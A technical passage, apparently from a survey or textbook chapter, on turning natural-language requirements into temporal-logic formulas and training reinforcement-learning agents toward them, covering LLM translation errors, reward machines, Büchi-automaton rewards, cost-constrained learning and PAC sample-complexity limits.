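| Robot instructions with varying places and objects | 91.0% | 88.5% | 80.0% |
| Nested formulas with new structures | 74.0% | 73.3% | 66.3% |

The small translator picks each symbol from a list of allowed options, so its output is always a valid formula, though not always the right one. Nesting is hard for all three, and *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) found the same pattern across several models. Success fell as the formula and its automaton got larger and the temporal operators were nested more deeply, while the length of the English sentence had a less consistent effect.

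Requirements from real documents are less tidy than robot commands. Newcomb and Ochoa gave six slightly older models 15 such requirements, five times each. The best, GPT 5.2, was right on 83% of first attempts. Across all models, a short rule that allowed manual override except under two conditions, EMCON and HERO, had a success rate of only 17%. GPT-5 mini produced a formula of this form:

G((automatic mode and not EMCON and not HERO) → X override permitted)

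When EMCON is active, the left-hand side is false, so the implication is true even if the system permits the override. The formula requires the system to permit the override in the normal case but does not forbid the override in the exceptional ones. It needs a prohibition such as G((EMCON or HERO) → not override permitted).

Timing errors are common too. In *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), GPT-4o correctly translated only 49 of 112 aerospace requirements. One of its formulas required an output as soon as the system entered a mode, although the requirement allowed a delay.

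Better models will make fewer mistakes, but engineers still need to know which translations to trust. *SCP-NL2TL* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) combines two tests. One translates the formula back into English and compares it with the original instruction. The other translates the instruction five times and measures how many of the results are equivalent. Agreement alone is weak evidence, since 37.5% of the STL translations that agreed with one another were wrong.

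They then used examples with known answers to set a cut-off so that the system would accept a wrong formula on at most a chosen share of all inputs. With a limit of 10%, it accepted 34.7% of GPT-5.2's STL translations and left the rest for a person. Because the limit is a share of all inputs, including rejected ones, up to 29% of the accepted formulas could still be wrong (0.10/0.347). For LTL, where GPT-5.2 made more errors, the system accepted nothing at this limit. Some of the errors may be defensible readings, because the benchmark pairs 114 of its instructions with conflicting reference formulas.

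### Finding the formula by asking about runs

Roy and Huang turn separating runs into a method for people who know what they want but cannot write LTL. The user only has to judge whether runs are acceptable:

1. The user labels a few runs as acceptable or not.
2. The program lists every formula up to a given size that agrees with these labels, and picks a short one as its current guess.
3. It compares the guess with a rival and finds a run on which they disagree.
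4. The user labels that run. The program discards every formula that disagrees with the label.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until no remaining rival differs from the guess.

In their example with the pickup rule, the program at one point produced a candidate formula that required only a later delivery. The run with two pickups and one delivery ruled it out. Given a hint that a delivery should follow each pickup, the program found the correct formula after 16 labels, including two initial ones. Without the hint, it needed 20.

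The method found all 36 target formulas in tests. It sometimes considered millions of formulas, but after the initial runs it needed on average only 6.2 more labels when any sequence of events was possible and 2.5 more when it used only runs possible in a given environment. It has to compare all rivals to be reliable. When it stopped after finding no difference among the three top-ranked rivals, it succeeded in only 40 to 64 of 80 trials in the environments. Random testing caught few of these failures, with 60 tests per formula exposing only 3 of 135 wrong formulas in the environments.

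These results come from a simulated user who never makes a mistake. One wrong label from a real user could permanently eliminate the correct formula. Wrong hints did similar damage when the program used them to narrow its search, cutting success to between 54% and 74%. They did no harm when the program used hints only to decide which competing formulas to compare first.

Restricting questions to possible runs saves effort but makes the result depend on the environment. In a simulated taxi task, "reach the goal" and "pick up the passenger, then reach the goal" were equivalent because the simulator did not allow a delivery without a pickup. If a later version allows one, the two formulas will no longer be equivalent, and the engineer may have the wrong one.

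### Refining a requirement that is too coarse to learn from

A correct formula can still give an agent too little guidance. Suppose an agent must reach a middle region and then a goal, but part of the middle region is a trap. Entering the trap completes the first stage, so the agent may learn to go there and then be unable to reach the goal.

Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma (2025), in *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications*, present a program called AutoSpec that corrects such problems. It breaks a task into stages, each of which requires the agent to reach one region while staying inside another. When the agent's success rate on a stage is too low, AutoSpec tries four changes in order:

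1. It shrinks the target to the part that successful runs reached, and removes places where runs failed from the safe region.
2. It adds a waypoint halfway along successful runs.
3. It restricts the starting region to the side from which runs succeeded.
4. It looks for a detour through another region already in the specification.

Ambadkar and colleagues prove that every run that satisfies the refined specification also satisfies the original. In a test with nine rooms, removing a trap from the goal region raised the success rate from 15% to 85%. In randomly generated layouts with 100 rooms, refinement raised it from about 20% to 60%, and average training time rose from 240 to 390 seconds.

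AutoSpec needs some successful runs to learn from. When a training algorithm spread its exploration over all stages at once, several stages had no successes, so AutoSpec could not refine them. Its proof also shows only that any run satisfying the refined specification satisfies the original. The refined specification may therefore exclude acceptable behaviour, and it keeps any mistake in the original that allows unsafe runs.

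The target success rate in these tests was 0.99 per stage, far above the final 60%. Even if every stage reached its target, five stages in a row would succeed with probability 0.99⁵, or about 95%. An engineer who needs 99% for the whole task has to set a stricter threshold for each stage.

### When the labels are wrong

In a simulator, the labelling function can read from the exact state whether a proposition such as *pedestrian* is true, but on a real car it relies on a camera and a neural network, both of which introduce errors.

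The formula G(pedestrian → X braking) requires that whenever a pedestrian is ahead, the car brakes at the next step. If the network mistakes a pedestrian for a signpost, the proposition *pedestrian* is false, so the implication is true and the car can drive on. A monitor that uses the same labels reports no violation, and a shield that uses them does not intervene. The formula and the proof are correct, but because they refer only to the labels, they do not guarantee that the car brakes for an actual pedestrian.

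Labelling errors therefore weaken any guarantee. If a policy satisfies the formula on its labels with probability 0.99 per trip, and the camera makes a relevant mistake on 3% of trips, the guaranteed probability on the real road is only 0.96. Averaging over several images only partly helps, because a dark coat at night can cause the same error in every image.

False alarms also cause trouble, because a safety automaton can never leave its *violated* state. If a camera takes ten images per second and each image has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of producing a false collision report, the chance of avoiding a false violation for ten minutes is about 0.25%.

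Detection errors also affect what an agent learns. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) studies reward machines, which are automata that give rewards as a task progresses. In one task, an agent must fetch coffee and then go to an office. If it falsely detects coffee, the machine moves to its next state and the agent heads for the office without the coffee. A program that tries to learn the reward machine from such runs can learn the wrong one.

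To fix this, they replace yes-or-no labels with probabilities. Suppose coffee is present 10% of the time, and the sensor reports it in 90% of cases where it is present and 5% of cases where it is absent. After one detection, the probability that coffee is present is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.045), or about 67%. The agent keeps a probability for each state of the reward machine and updates it with every reading. In their tests, this worked about as well as reward machines written by hand.

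The calculation requires the sensor's error rates, which can change with weather, lighting or a dirty lens. Engineers also have to decide how probable the presence of a pedestrian must be before the car brakes. They should therefore test the labelling function separately, in the conditions where the car will drive, and state its error rate alongside any guarantee about the formula.

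## Training the agent toward the requirement with rewards and cost limits

A learning algorithm needs a number after every step, but a formula is only true or false of a whole run. Engineers therefore reward the agent based on the transitions of the formula's automaton.

### Building the product model

Take the patrol task "visit A and B again and again, and never enter C", written G F A and G F B and G(not C). The cart moves between four cells. A hall has A to its left, B to its right and C below it, and every route between A and B passes through the hall. The automaton needs three states:

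| Automaton state | Cart enters A | Cart enters B | Cart enters C | Cart enters the hall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| needs A | go to *needs B* | stay | go to *violated* | stay |
| needs B | stay | go to *needs A* (accepting) | go to *violated* | stay |
| violated | stay | stay | stay | stay |

A run satisfies the formula exactly when it takes the accepting transition infinitely often. An automaton with this kind of condition is called a Büchi automaton.

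The product model pairs each cell with each automaton state, which gives 4 × 3 = 12 pairs. A cart that starts in the hall and has not broken the rule can only be in four of them:

| Product state | Left | Right | Down |
|---|---|---|---|
| (hall, needs A) | (A, needs B) | (B, needs A) | (C, violated) |
| (A, needs B) | – | (hall, needs B) | – |
| (hall, needs B) | (A, needs B) | (B, needs A), accepting | (C, violated) |
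| (B, needs A) | (hall, needs A) | – | – |

The probabilities of the original model carry over. If a move to the right slips into C 10% of the time, the same move from (hall, needs B) leads to (C, violated) with probability 0.1.

The two hall rows show why the agent must observe the automaton state. The cart should go left if it needs to visit A next and right if it needs to visit B. If the policy's only input is the cart's location and it always picks the same direction in the hall, the cart will only ever visit one room. A policy that chooses left or right with equal probability would eventually visit both, but each leg of the patrol would take four steps on average instead of two. If the rule also forbade two visits to A in a row, this random policy would soon break it.

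Software can track the automaton state during learning without building the whole table. Hasanbeig, Kantaros and colleagues (2019) construct the product "on the fly" in this way in *Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Control Synthesis with Probabilistic Satisfaction Guarantees*. Their agent needs the automaton and the labels, but it doesn't need to know the transition probabilities in advance.

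The product can still become large. *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes a simulated nursery robot that must check on a baby, return to the charger, fetch an adult if the baby wakes, and stay out of a danger zone. The formula for this task produced an automaton with 47 states, so a grid of 20 cells became a product of 940 states.

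### Why a reward for every accepting transition can fail

An obvious reward is 1 for each accepting transition, but the total then depends on how often the agent makes progress, while the formula requires only that progress never stop. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez et al., 2018) compares two policies. The first always takes an accepting transition every ten steps. With probability 0.5, the second takes one at every step; otherwise it never takes any. The first policy satisfies the formula with probability 1 and earns an average of 0.1 per step. The second satisfies it with probability 0.5 but earns an average of 0.5 per step, so the agent chooses the second.

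This flaw affected the first method of this kind. Sadigh, Kim and colleagues (2014), in *A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes*, used Rabin automata, which have one or more pairs of good and bad state sets. A Rabin automaton accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run visits the good set infinitely often and the bad set only finitely often. They gave a positive reward for good states and a negative one for bad states, and trained a separate policy for each pair. They stated as a theorem that this procedure will find a policy that satisfies the formula with probability 1 if one exists, the penalty is large enough and the discount factor is close enough to 1.

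Hahn and colleagues refuted the theorem with a grid of four cells. The agent must end up staying forever in either of two goal cells and must never enter a trap. From the start, the action *go* leads to one goal with probability p and to the other with probability 1 − p. Going once and then resting therefore satisfies the formula with certainty. But each Rabin pair gives a reward for only one of the goals, so an agent that lands in the other goal moves on and may fall into the trap. With p = 0.5, each of the two trained policies succeeds only two times in three. A larger penalty does not help, because the problem is having to choose a pair before knowing where the agent will land.

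Büchi automata avoid this problem because they have only one kind of transition to count. Learning to act under a Rabin condition remains awkward, which *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) gives as a reason for using Büchi automata instead.

### Two rewards that rank policies correctly

Hahn and colleagues replace the stream of rewards with a single reward. After each accepting transition, the run either ends with probability 1 − ζ, in which case the agent receives a reward of 1, or continues. A patrol that keeps making accepting transitions forever collects the reward with probability 1, however slow it is, while one that gets stuck after k accepting transitions collects it with probability 1 − ζᵏ.

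The second probability should be close to zero, so ζ must be close to 1. For a run that gets stuck after ten accepting transitions, the chance of an undeserved reward is 65% with ζ = 0.9, 9.6% with ζ = 0.99 and 1% with ζ = 0.999.

They prove that above some threshold for ζ, every policy that maximises the expected reward also maximises the probability of satisfying the formula. Their proof shows what the threshold depends on. It is enough that

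(1 − ζ) · f < δ

where f is the largest expected number of accepting transitions before a run settles into its long-term behaviour, and δ is the gap in success probability between the best policy and the next best. If f is 40 and δ is 0.01, ζ must exceed 0.99975. An engineer who does not know the environment knows neither number, and so cannot check that ζ is high enough. The next section returns to this problem, which no choice of reward removes.

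A high ζ also delays the reward. With ζ = 0.999, the cart makes 1,000 accepting transitions on average before it receives a reward, which takes 4,000 steps of perfect patrolling. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2020) acknowledge in *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives* that late rewards require long training episodes, and they propose a version that gives the reward earlier.

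In the 2018 paper's experiments, Q-learning found the correct success probability on 21 small models, the largest with 122 states. A program with full knowledge of each model confirmed the results. One model was designed to mislead the learner. One of its branches has many accepting transitions but ends in failure, while the other has none until it reaches a cycle that succeeds. With a low ζ, Q-learning gave both branches the same value, and a policy that chose between them at random succeeded half the time. It chose the right branch only when ζ was high enough. In theory any ζ below 1 works for this model, so the failure came from numerical learning on a limited number of episodes.

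Bozkurt and colleagues obtain a similar result with two discount factors:

- At an accepting state, the agent receives 1 − γ_B, and γ_B discounts whatever comes later.
- At any other state, it receives nothing, and a factor γ much closer to 1 discounts the future.

Waiting between accepting states therefore costs almost nothing. They used γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999. The patrol takes four steps per loop, one of them accepting, so its value is

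(1 − γ_B) / (1 − γ_B γ³) = 0.01 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.99999³) ≈ 0.997

This value is close to the safe patrol's true success probability of 1. With a single discount factor of 0.99, it would be only 0.25. Suppose another pair of rooms allows a loop of two steps, but the cart falls into C on the way there with probability 0.4. This risky plan is worth about 0.30 under the single factor, so it beats the safe patrol, but under the two factors it is worth 0.60 and the safe patrol is worth more.

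In one test, a robot had to reach a safe cell on a slippery grid. The shortest route carried a 20% risk of entering an unsafe cell. After 100,000 training episodes, the robot took a longer route that avoided unsafe cells with probability 1. The delivery cart faced the same choice between its two routes, but here nobody had to set a collision penalty. The robot still entered unsafe cells during training.

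Deterministic Büchi automata cannot express some formulas, such as F G A ("eventually stay in A for ever"). This formula allows the cart to enter and leave A many times before it settles, so a deterministic automaton would have to detect the final arrival when it happens. A limit-deterministic Büchi automaton instead gives the agent an extra action for declaring that the cart will stay in A from now on. After the declaration, the automaton is deterministic and leaving A means failure. The agent learns when to declare in the same way as it learns to move. If it declares too early, it loses that episode and can try again in the next.

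For the patrol, rewards can also come sooner. *Reinforcement Learning of Control Policy for Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (Oura, Sakakibara and Ushio, 2020) uses an automaton with several accepting sets and a record of which ones the agent has visited recently. The cart would then earn a reward at A as well as at B, but not for repeatedly returning to the same room.

### Reward machines

A reward machine is the kind of automaton used in the coffee task. An engineer can derive one from a formula or write it directly. The patrol automaton becomes a reward machine if the transition from *needs B* to *needs A* gives a reward of 1 and every other transition gives 0. Reward machines suit tasks that finish, such as "fetch the key, then open the door". For tasks that never finish, the rewards on the transitions have the same problem with frequency as before.

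The main advantage is that the agent can learn several lessons from one step. Suppose that the cart, which still needs A, moves from the hall into B. Its real experience is worth nothing. But the machine also determines what would have happened if the cart had made the same move while needing B: it would have earned 1. *Reward Machines* (2020) calls these additional lessons counterfactual experiences and feeds them to the learning algorithm along with the real one. With an empty Q-table and a step size of 1, the two updates are:

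- Q((hall, needs A), right) stays at 0. This is the real experience.
- Q((hall, needs B), right) becomes 1. This is the counterfactual one.

The cart now knows what to do after visiting A, although it has never been there.

*Reward Machines* proves that Q-learning with these extra updates still converges to an optimal policy, because each counterfactual experience follows the environment's true probabilities. *Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that this works because the machine's state doesn't affect how the environment changes. An engineer has to make sure this is true. For example, if a loaded cart needs a longer braking distance and only the reward machine records the load, an experience from an empty cart is wrong for a loaded one, so the load belongs in the environment state.

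Counterfactual experiences do not help if the cart never reaches B. *Do It for HER* (Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines them with hindsight experience replay, which changes the goal after an attempt. If a robot was supposed to deliver a box to one point and left it at another, the algorithm also stores the attempt as a successful delivery to the second point. This lets the robot learn how to deliver boxes before it has delivered one correctly. In the paper's continuous control tasks, the combination worked better than counterfactual experiences alone.

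### Intermediate rewards can lead the agent astray

Most methods add rewards for partial progress, because an agent rewarded only for completing a long task may never learn to complete it. Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026), in *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, measured the benefit on a task in which an agent must pick up a key and open a door. Their reward machine rewarded the agent for picking up the key as well as for opening the door, and the agent observed the machine's state. They trained this agent five times on each grid size with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, and did the same for an agent with only the ordinary reward for opening the door.

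On a 7 × 7 grid, both agents opened the door in about 12 steps. On a 12 × 12 grid, the agent with the reward machine took 27 steps on average, and the other took 926 and usually failed. The comparison does not separate the effect of the extra reward from that of the extra information.

Rewards for partial progress can also keep an agent from completing a task. In a second task, a cart had to balance a pole while visiting region A, then move to region B and stay there. It earned 1 point per step at first, 2 per step once it had reached A, and 10 per step in B. Some trained policies stayed near A because they could reliably earn 2 points per step there, and crossing to B risked dropping the pole. They scored around 800 per episode, while successful policies scored around 3,000.

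Gómez Ruiz and colleagues fixed this with an STL formula that is true if, at some point between steps 100 and 200, the cart begins 300 consecutive steps on the wrong side of the track. When the formula became true, the episode ended and the agent stopped collecting reward. All ten training runs then learned the full task. The fix worked because the designers had seen the failure and could describe it.

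Bansal gives a less obvious example in *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*. A robot must reach either room 1 or room 2, and then room 3. An obstacle makes room 1 harder to reach, so the learning algorithm settles on room 2, which has no direct path to room 3. Compositional methods avoid this by learning a separate policy for each leg, then using the legs' measured success rates to plan the whole route. A route that starts with an easy leg then scores badly if the next leg is likely to fail.

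### Rewards for deadlines

The patrol automaton records the order of events but not their timing. A rule such as "after visiting a target, return to the centre within 30 steps" requires a clock, and may require several at once, because each additional step spent in the target starts a new deadline. Using the STL robustness score as a reward does not solve this, because the score depends on the history of the run and the agent observes only the current state.

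*Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) presents a reward machine that keeps a list of clocks, one for each pending deadline. The agent observes this list along with the environment state. When a rule splits into two duties, the machine divides the reward between them, so the agent earns the full amount only by fulfilling both. Near the edge of a region, the machine counts the condition as partly satisfied, which rewards the agent for keeping a margin.

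A policy whose expected return reaches the maximum of 1 provably satisfies the formula with probability 1. A lower expected return gives at best a lower bound on the success probability. The list of deadlines has a fixed length, and when it is full, the machine treats a new deadline as missed. This reduces the agent's reward but cannot make a violation count as a success.

The tests used five simulated systems: a cart with a pole, three robot arms and a robotic hand. Each had to visit a region on one side, then one on the other, and never go too far in either direction. A harder version added the 30-step deadline. The competing agents received the robustness score as their reward and had either a recurrent network or the last 5, 50 or 500 observations as memory. Every agent trained for 400,000 steps, with five repetitions.

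Without the deadline, the new method quickly reached a satisfaction rate of 100%, and the other methods came close only on one robot arm. With the deadline, the other methods did much worse, while the new method stayed at or near the best possible rate. Even the agents that could see all 500 steps of an episode struggled, so having the information was not enough. The test changed the memory and the reward together, so it does not show how much each contributed.

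### One policy for many formulas

The methods so far train a new policy for each formula, which is slow if a warehouse changes its rules every week. *DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2025) trains one policy that can follow formulas it has not seen before. It works with short instructions of the form "reach this while avoiding that":

1. In training, the agent practises on random sequences of such instructions, which become longer as it improves.
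2. When it receives a new formula, software translates it into a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton and searches for paths that lead to an accepting cycle.
3. Each path becomes a sequence of instructions. For the patrol, the sequence is "reach A while avoiding C, then reach B while avoiding C", repeated for ever.
4. A value network estimates the agent's chance of completing each sequence from where it is. The agent follows the best one and chooses again when the automaton changes state.

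Step 4 guards against the mistake in Bansal's example because the agent rates the whole sequence before it sets off. In simulated grid and navigation tasks, *DeepLTL* satisfied more formulas than earlier methods for following new formulas. But the value network's estimate is not a guarantee. It may be wrong for a combination of instructions unlike those in training, so a new formula needs testing even if the agent needs no further training.

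### Training without the automaton

An automaton can become too large to build because, in the worst case, its size grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. Some requirements, such as "do task a any number of times, then do task b exactly as many times", have no finite automaton because it would have to count without limit.

*Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (Brozovich, Zhang and Ying, 2026) uses a neural network, called the predictor, that learns what to remember from the run so far. The predictor estimates the probability that the agent will satisfy the requirement. The policy, or actor, receives the predictor's internal features along with the current state. Training requires only a program that checks whether a recorded run satisfied the requirement, not an automaton.

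The idea is that progress on a task changes the chance of completing it, so a network that predicts this chance must keep track of progress. The proof assumes that the predictor's error is at most ε and that, at any given place, two different automaton states lead to success probabilities that differ by more than 4ε.

This condition can fail in the patrol task. Early in a long run, a good patrol policy will almost certainly complete another loop whether it needs A or B next, so both probabilities are close to 1 and the prediction alone is not enough to distinguish the two states. In practice, the features held more information than the proof relies on. On two patrol-like tasks for a simulated four-legged robot, a linear classifier recovered the correct automaton state from the features more than 99.5% of the time.

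On the more complicated of these tasks, the robot had to visit two landmarks again and again, go to a third whenever it had passed a fourth, and avoid both a forbidden area and a moving robot. These are the average rewards over five training runs:

| Method | Sees the automaton state | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Actor-Predictor | no | 0.091 ± 0.003 |
| CyclER | yes | 0.072 ± 0.022 |
| LCER | yes | 0.057 ± 0.033 |

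Actor-Predictor learned most slowly but gave the most consistent results. Its lead over CyclER, which rewards progress around the automaton's cycles, is within the spread of CyclER's results. The reward counts completed rounds, so a faster patrol can make up for more collisions, and the table does not show how safe each policy was.

In the counting task, four of the five runs learned to do each task nine times, and the fifth never got past doing each task once. CyclER, using a 137-state automaton that could count to 15, reached a count of two. Brozovich and colleagues show that training is possible where no automaton exists. However, adding a proof or a shield later is then harder, because both need an explicit record of progress, and a network's features do not provide one that anyone can inspect.

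### Putting a limit on cost

All these methods combine the whole requirement into one reward. Constrained reinforcement learning keeps the task and the safety rule apart. A constrained MDP has a reward and a separate cost, and the agent has to solve this problem:

maximise the expected return, subject to expected cost ≤ d

The designer sets the limit d. To connect it to a formula, the designer can set the cost to 1 when the automaton enters *violated* and to 0 otherwise. The automaton can enter that state at most once per run, so the expected cost equals the probability of breaking the rule. A limit of d = 0.01 then requires the agent to satisfy the rule with probability at least 0.99.

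This only works if the cost is not discounted. Many algorithms apply the same discount factor to costs as to rewards. With a factor of 0.99, a violation at step 459 counts for less than 0.01, so a policy that is certain to break the rule at that point would still meet the limit.

The most common way to solve the problem is the Lagrangian method. It subtracts the cost from the reward, multiplied by a penalty λ, and adjusts λ as training proceeds:

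λ ← max(0, λ + η (measured cost − d))

The penalty rises when the agent exceeds the limit and falls, though never below zero, when the agent stays under it. The designer sets the acceptable level of risk rather than the penalty, and does not need to know in advance how dangerous each route is.

In the delivery cart example, the short route returned 9.5 before any penalty and caused a collision on 5% of trips, while the long route returned 8 and caused none. With the limit d set at 0.01 collisions per trip, the cart takes the short route as long as λ is below 30. Its collision rate is then 0.04 above the limit, so λ rises. Once λ is above 30, the cart switches to the long route and its collision rate drops to 0.01 below the limit, so λ falls. λ therefore moves toward the break-even penalty of 30 without the designer having to calculate it.

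But λ falls when the cart takes the long route and rises four times as fast when it takes the short one, so the cart ends up taking the short route on one trip in five. This is the optimal solution. It causes 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 collisions per trip, exactly the limit, and returns 8.3 on average, more than the long route alone. The cart still uses the dangerous route, even though a completely safe one is available, because the limit allows it. Over 100 trips, it has a 63% chance of at least one collision.

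A limit on expected cost therefore does not bound the cost of any single run. If an agent may spend an average of 25 steps per episode in danger, it can spend 25 steps in every episode, or 250 steps in every tenth episode and none in the others. Setting d to zero rules out the short route, but only if a perfectly safe alternative exists. If every route carries even a small risk, λ keeps growing until the cart stays parked.

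### Violations during training

The penalty starts low and rises only after the agent has caused harm. Suppose λ starts at 0, η is 10, and the algorithm updates λ after every 100 trips. Each update on the short route adds 10 × 0.04 = 0.4, so λ reaches 30 after 75 updates. By then the cart has made 7,500 trips and had about 375 collisions.

A larger η shortens this phase but makes λ overshoot. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) describes the resulting swings in penalty and cost, which bring new violations each time. The standard update responds only to the excess cost accumulated over time. Stooke and colleagues made λ depend also on the current excess and on how fast the cost is rising. This damped the swings and reduced violations during training, but the agent still had to incur some cost before λ could respond.

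Benchmarks allow such violations. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced Safety Gym, in which simulated robots move to goals or push boxes among hazards. Each unsafe step adds a cost of 1, and the limit in the main experiments was an average of 25 per 1,000-step episode. Algorithms without a constraint earned high rewards by driving through the hazards. Lagrangian versions brought the average cost down to about the limit but earned lower rewards. Constrained policy optimisation, a more elaborate method, is designed to keep the cost within the limit at every update, but approximation errors often left the cost above it.

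An agent that met this limit from its first episode would still take 250,000 unsafe steps over 10 million steps of training. These steps do no physical damage in a simulator, but Hasanbeig (2020) points out in *Safe and Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints* that a physical system may break before it has explored anything useful.

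## What can be guaranteed from a finite number of trials

Designers who train an agent in simulation may care mainly about the final policy. They want to know how many trials it takes for that policy to satisfy the formula about as often as any policy could. For most LTL formulas, no number of trials can guarantee this unless the designers already know something about the environment.

### What PAC means

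A "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee has two numbers that the user chooses. The error ε is how far the learned policy's probability of satisfying the formula may fall below the best achievable, and δ is the highest allowed chance that the shortfall exceeds ε. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, training must have at least a 99% chance of producing a policy whose probability of satisfying the formula is within five percentage points of the best achievable.

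For a given formula, the number of samples N may depend only on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, and it may grow no faster than a polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and those two numbers. The same N must be enough for every environment of that size, whatever its transition probabilities.

In 2021, Yang and colleagues proved that an LTL formula has such a guarantee if and only if it is finitary, meaning that a fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether a run satisfies it. "The cart is off the crossing now and at the next step" is finitary because two steps are enough. F dock, G(not collision) and the patrol formula are not finitary. The theorem holds even for a learner that can try any action in any state without first having to reach that state.

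### Two environments that look the same

The proof uses a pair of environments. In both, the agent starts in state g and has two actions, and h and q are states it can never leave:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Environment 1 | To h with probability p, otherwise stay in g | To q with probability p, otherwise stay in g |
| Environment 2 | To q with probability p, otherwise stay in g | To h with probability p, otherwise stay in g |

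The requirement is F h, "eventually reach h". In each environment, the agent reaches h with probability 1 if it keeps repeating the right action, and never reaches it if it keeps repeating the wrong one. But until the agent first leaves g, its data look the same in both environments.

The chance of seeing an exit from g in N trials is at most 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. For p = 0.000001 and N = 10,000, that is about 1%. In the other 99% of cases, the agent has to guess. Mixing the two actions does not help, because any policy's success probabilities in the two environments add up to 1, so a policy that succeeds 90% of the time in one succeeds 10% of the time in the other.

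More trials help for a particular p, but no N is large enough for every p. Yang and colleagues show that the learner needs at least

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

With δ = 0.1, this is 16 samples for p = 0.1, about 1,600 for p = 0.001 and 1.6 million for p = 0.000001.

The agent needs the same information for "never reach q", or G(not q), as for reaching h. Both actions leave g with probability p at every step, so every run ends up in h or q with probability 1, and avoiding q forever amounts to reaching h. A violation of G(not q) shows after finitely many steps, but even 10,000 steps without one reveal little about the next million. The full proof constructs a similar pair of environments for every formula that is not finitary.

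*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) independently proves a weaker result, that no PAC algorithm works for the whole class of safety requirements. This result does not determine which individual requirements are learnable, whereas the theorem of Yang and colleagues does so for every LTL formula.

The proof by Alur and colleagues amounts to giving the cart a choice between a safe loop and one on which it collides with a tiny probability at every step. If the cart stays on the second loop forever, it will collide with probability 1, however small the risk per step. Raising that risk from zero to one in a million therefore lowers the probability of satisfying the rule from 1 to 0. Discounted rewards change only slightly when the transition probabilities do, which is why PAC algorithms exist for them.

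Yang and colleagues also tested 15 combinations of reward scheme and learning algorithm, including the rewards of Sadigh, Hahn, Bozkurt and their colleagues. In the two-action environment, they lowered p from 0.1 to 0.001 and measured how many samples each combination needed for a 90% chance of a near-optimal policy. The number of samples needed rose steeply as p fell, and a grid world showed the same pattern. The proof does not depend on these tests, but they show that the problem already appears at a probability of one in a thousand.

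### Fix a horizon

Changing the requirement to "reach h within 100 steps" makes it finitary. An event too rare to show up in enough training data then has little effect on the probability of success. With p = 0.000001, even the best policy succeeds only 0.01% of the time, so choosing the wrong action lowers the probability of success by at most 0.01 percentage points. With p = 0.01, the right action succeeds 63% of the time and the wrong one never does, but 10,000 trials will almost certainly be enough to tell the two actions apart.

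The number of samples can still be enormous. For one existing algorithm, Yang and colleagues derive an upper bound that grows with

(|S| |A| H³/ε² + |S|² |A| H⁴/ε) · log(1/δ)

where |S| is the number of states in the product model, |A| is the number of actions and H is the horizon. For a cart that acts ten times a second, one hour is 36,000 steps, and H³ alone is about 47 trillion. The algorithm may need far fewer samples in practice, but then the formula does not provide the guarantee.

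A requirement with a deadline also doesn't constrain what happens after the deadline. A cart with a one-in-a-million chance of collision per step has a 96% chance of getting through an hour safely. If it kept driving after each collision, it would average about 72 collisions over a working year of 2,000 hours.

### Assume something about the environment

A PAC guarantee without a deadline is possible if the learner knows a lower bound on every non-zero transition probability. Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, describe how such a learner works for requirements of the form "eventually reach the goal":

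1. It counts how often each action led to each next state.
2. It lowers each observed frequency by a margin c = √(ln(2/δ′)/(2n)), where n is the number of tries and δ′ is the allowed chance of error for that estimate.
3. It computes a lower bound on success by treating the unassigned probability as failure, and an upper bound by treating it as success.
4. It collects more data until the two bounds are close enough.

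For example, if 900 of 1,000 tries reached the goal and δ′ is 0.01, the margin is about 0.05, so the success probability is between 0.85 and 0.95.

This breaks down when the agent can cycle between states forever, because each state's upper bound then depends on the others' and stays at 1 however much data the learner collects. Merging the loop into a single state solves the problem, but the learner first needs enough data to establish with high confidence that it has found all the exits. The known lower bound on outcome probabilities helps with this. If every possible outcome has a probability of at least 0.01, the chance of missing a particular one in 1,000 tries is at most about 0.004%.

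If the assumption is wrong, the guarantee fails without warning. About 99.9% of such tests would miss an exit with a probability of one in a million. An engineer can look up the smallest probability in a simulator that draws its random events from a list. Nobody knows it for a real warehouse, where it might be the chance that a shelf collapses. The same caution applies to shields with PAC guarantees, which a later section covers.

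A limit on how long success takes may be easier to justify. *PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* (2026) covers two-player games, which include MDPs as the case where one player has no choices. It assumes a bound L on the expected conditional distance, roughly the average number of steps an optimal strategy takes to reach the goal in the runs that reach it. Stopping after H = 2(L + 1)/ε steps then lowers the success probability by at most ε/2, so the learner can solve a problem with a deadline instead. For L = 50 and ε = 0.01, the deadline is 10,200 steps. This assumption excludes the two-action environment with p = 0.000001, where success takes a million steps on average.

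Yang and colleagues mention a more modest option, in which the algorithm runs for a set time and reports the ε it has achieved. That ε may be 1, which gives no information about the policy, but the user can at least see this.

### Discount the logic

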